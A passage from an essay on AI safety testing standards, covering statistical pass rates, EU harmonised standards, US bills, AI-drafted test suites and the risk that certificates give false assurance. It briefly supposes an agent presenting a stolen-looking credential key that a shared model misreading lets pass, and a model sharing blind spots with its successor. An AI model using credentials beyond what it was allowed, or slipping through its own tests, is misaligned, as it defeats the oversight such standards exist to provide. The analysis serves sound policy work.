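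ARI would also have the regulator investigate any marked difference between two examinations. This is sensible for documents and configurations, but for tests of behaviour the regulator would have to allow for chance. If an assistant's true leak rate is 0.3% and the limit is 0.5%, it passes a test of 3,700 outputs about 57% of the time, so two careful laboratories would reach different verdicts about half the time. Nearly all of these differences would be between a pass and an inconclusive result, and would need no investigation. A pass from one laboratory and a fail from the other would be a much better reason to suspect an error or bad faith.

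### What legal force a pass could have

The strongest legal effect a standard can have in the EU is a presumption of conformity. If a product conforms to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company doesn't need to prove compliance in another way, and an authority that disagrees has to give its own reasons.

Few AI companies can use the presumption of conformity yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that EN 18286:2026 was the first of these standards to be referenced in the EU's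 Official Journal. The others are still in development. EN 18286 covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so the first presumption under the AI Act concerns a company's procedures, not the behaviour of its models.

The AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write the standards. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead and presents it as a comparable tool. According to the European Parliament note, however, only a harmonised standard can provide the presumption, so a developer that signs the Code gets a recognised way to show compliance without that legal advantage.

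ETSI can't fill the gap on its own initiative. ETSI (2025) explains that the EU has to request a harmonised standard and cite it in the Official Journal. EN 304 223 is a full European Standard but gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Until the Commission makes a request, a test suite for frontier models would get its force from contracts, or from regulators who chose to accept its results as evidence.

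If a request comes, the committee should decide early how the test relates to the standard. A limit in a separate test specification would have the same legal effect as the standard only if the cited standard made it a requirement. The drafters would then be writing something close to law, and the public would have good reason to want to see how they did it. Transparency is already a concern. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November for more transparency about the organisations that write the harmonised AI standards.

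In the United States, a test could become a condition for release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing:

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What a developer must satisfy |
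|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal or external deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government's approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Conformance clauses would fit most easily into the SAFE AI Act, because its evaluators would need written standards to test against. They would also be useful under the MONITOR Act, since a developer that is refused a licence will want to know which requirement it failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have no binding federal standard, so two of them could hold the same model to different requirements.

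The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the act in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait at the current pace of progress. A standards committee could use the time to start writing the tests, but it might not finish them, since ETSI's first suite for GSM phones took two years to write.

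### Tests written by AI

The shortage of test writers is one reason to give the job to a language model. Käärik said in his April 2026 talk that AI-assisted writing of test code was already standard practice, but he also described why standards are hard for these models. Software often cuts a long document into pieces before a model reads it, which can separate a requirement from its conditions. The model may confuse an explanatory sentence with a binding one. When a clause refers to a definition elsewhere, the model may fill in the definition from its training data without any sign that it has done so. Researchers at the University of Pavia tried more than 800 artificial questions on over 50 ETSI standards and found that information about the clause structure improved retrieval of the right passages.

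A misreading does the most damage when the same model writes both the test and the product. Under the credential clause, an agent "presents" a key even if the other system rejects it. Suppose a model leaves out this part of the definition when it writes the safeguard and the test. The safeguard then blocks only keys likely to work, and the test counts only successful logins. If the agent tries key B and the archive rejects it, the test records a pass because it contains the same mistake as the product. Käärik calls this a "sophisticated consistency check", not independent verification.

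Käärik recommends separate contexts for writing and checking, so that the checking model doesn't see the writing model's reasoning. This stops one session from copying another's error, but the same model may well misread the same sentence twice. Models from different companies are better, though they have learned from much of the same text. He therefore wants a person to review the work when somebody decides what the standard requires.

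ETSI plans to build this review into a method called SAITEMS (Smart AI-Assisted Testing Methodology for Standards). Software would extract requirements from the base standard and help turn them into test objectives, test purposes, more detailed test descriptions and finally executable tests. The descriptions would be written in TDL, ETSI's Test Description Language. A parser can catch structural errors in TDL immediately, and an expert on the standard can read it without knowing how to run a test. Once the expert has approved the interpretation, a standardised mapping converts TDL into TTCN-3. ETSI intends to try the method on real standards and publish it with a prototype open-source tool and a user guide.

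The weak point is the reviewer's attention, because a fluent draft is easy to approve. A parser can confirm that a test description is well formed, but only the reviewer can notice that it counts the wrong logins. ETSI could ask reviewers to write down the expected result for a sample of clauses before they see the model's version. It could also include some descriptions with deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers catch. According to ETSI (2026), speakers at its testing conference that week said more generally that automation needs human insight and traceability to be of real value.

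AI safety standards create a conflict of interest that protocol standards don't, because the best models for drafting tests come from the companies whose products the tests would cover. A model might share blind spots with its successor, and a developer whose servers handled the drafting could keep a copy of any secret test cases. A committee could reduce both problems by drafting with an open-weight model on its own computers, even if a stronger model were available.

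### Whether a certificate gives false assurance

Some critics would rather have no certificate than one that people misunderstand. They argue that a customer sees the word "certified" but not the list of tested settings, and that a minister may treat a passed test as a reason to stop asking questions. Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry. They fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and note that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

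A hypothetical example shows when the critics would be right. Suppose 10 of every 100 agents on the market are unsafe, and a test passes all the safe agents and half of the unsafe ones. Five of the 95 certified agents are then unsafe, so buying a certified agent roughly halves a customer's chance of getting an unsafe one. But if customers trust the certificate so much that they give these agents three times as much access, and harm grows in proportion to access, the expected harm per agent rises by more than half. The certificate reduces expected harm here only if access less than doubles. Agents with more access would also do more work for customers, so some of the extra risk may be worth taking.

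Defenders of testing reply that the alternative is private judgement, which can be just as wrong and is harder to correct. Developers sometimes decide that a model is below a threshold without having published the number that would put a model above it. Governments can be equally opaque, and ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. When a test is public, outsiders can find its faults, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench Verified, and a developer that fails can see why.

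This reply is convincing only if the test adds to expert judgement rather than replacing it, because a pass on an alignment test wouldn't show how much METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models depended on the models' limited capabilities. The reply is also weaker for tests whose cases have to stay secret, because fewer people can check them.

The design of the scheme can reduce false assurance. Brundage and colleagues want findings to come with stated assumptions and to lapse automatically when these no longer hold. Under ARI's blueprint, no examination result would give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability, and private verifiers would lose their protection once the government relied mainly on their work. A certified developer could therefore still be liable for harm that the test missed, and so could a careless verifier.

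Under an EU presumption of conformity, a developer could cite its pass when something went wrong, but the presumption also gives developers a strong reason to take the test. The Commission could keep most of that incentive, and limit what a developer could claim from a pass, by requesting standards with narrow clauses. Passing a test on credentials would then create a presumption only about credentials.
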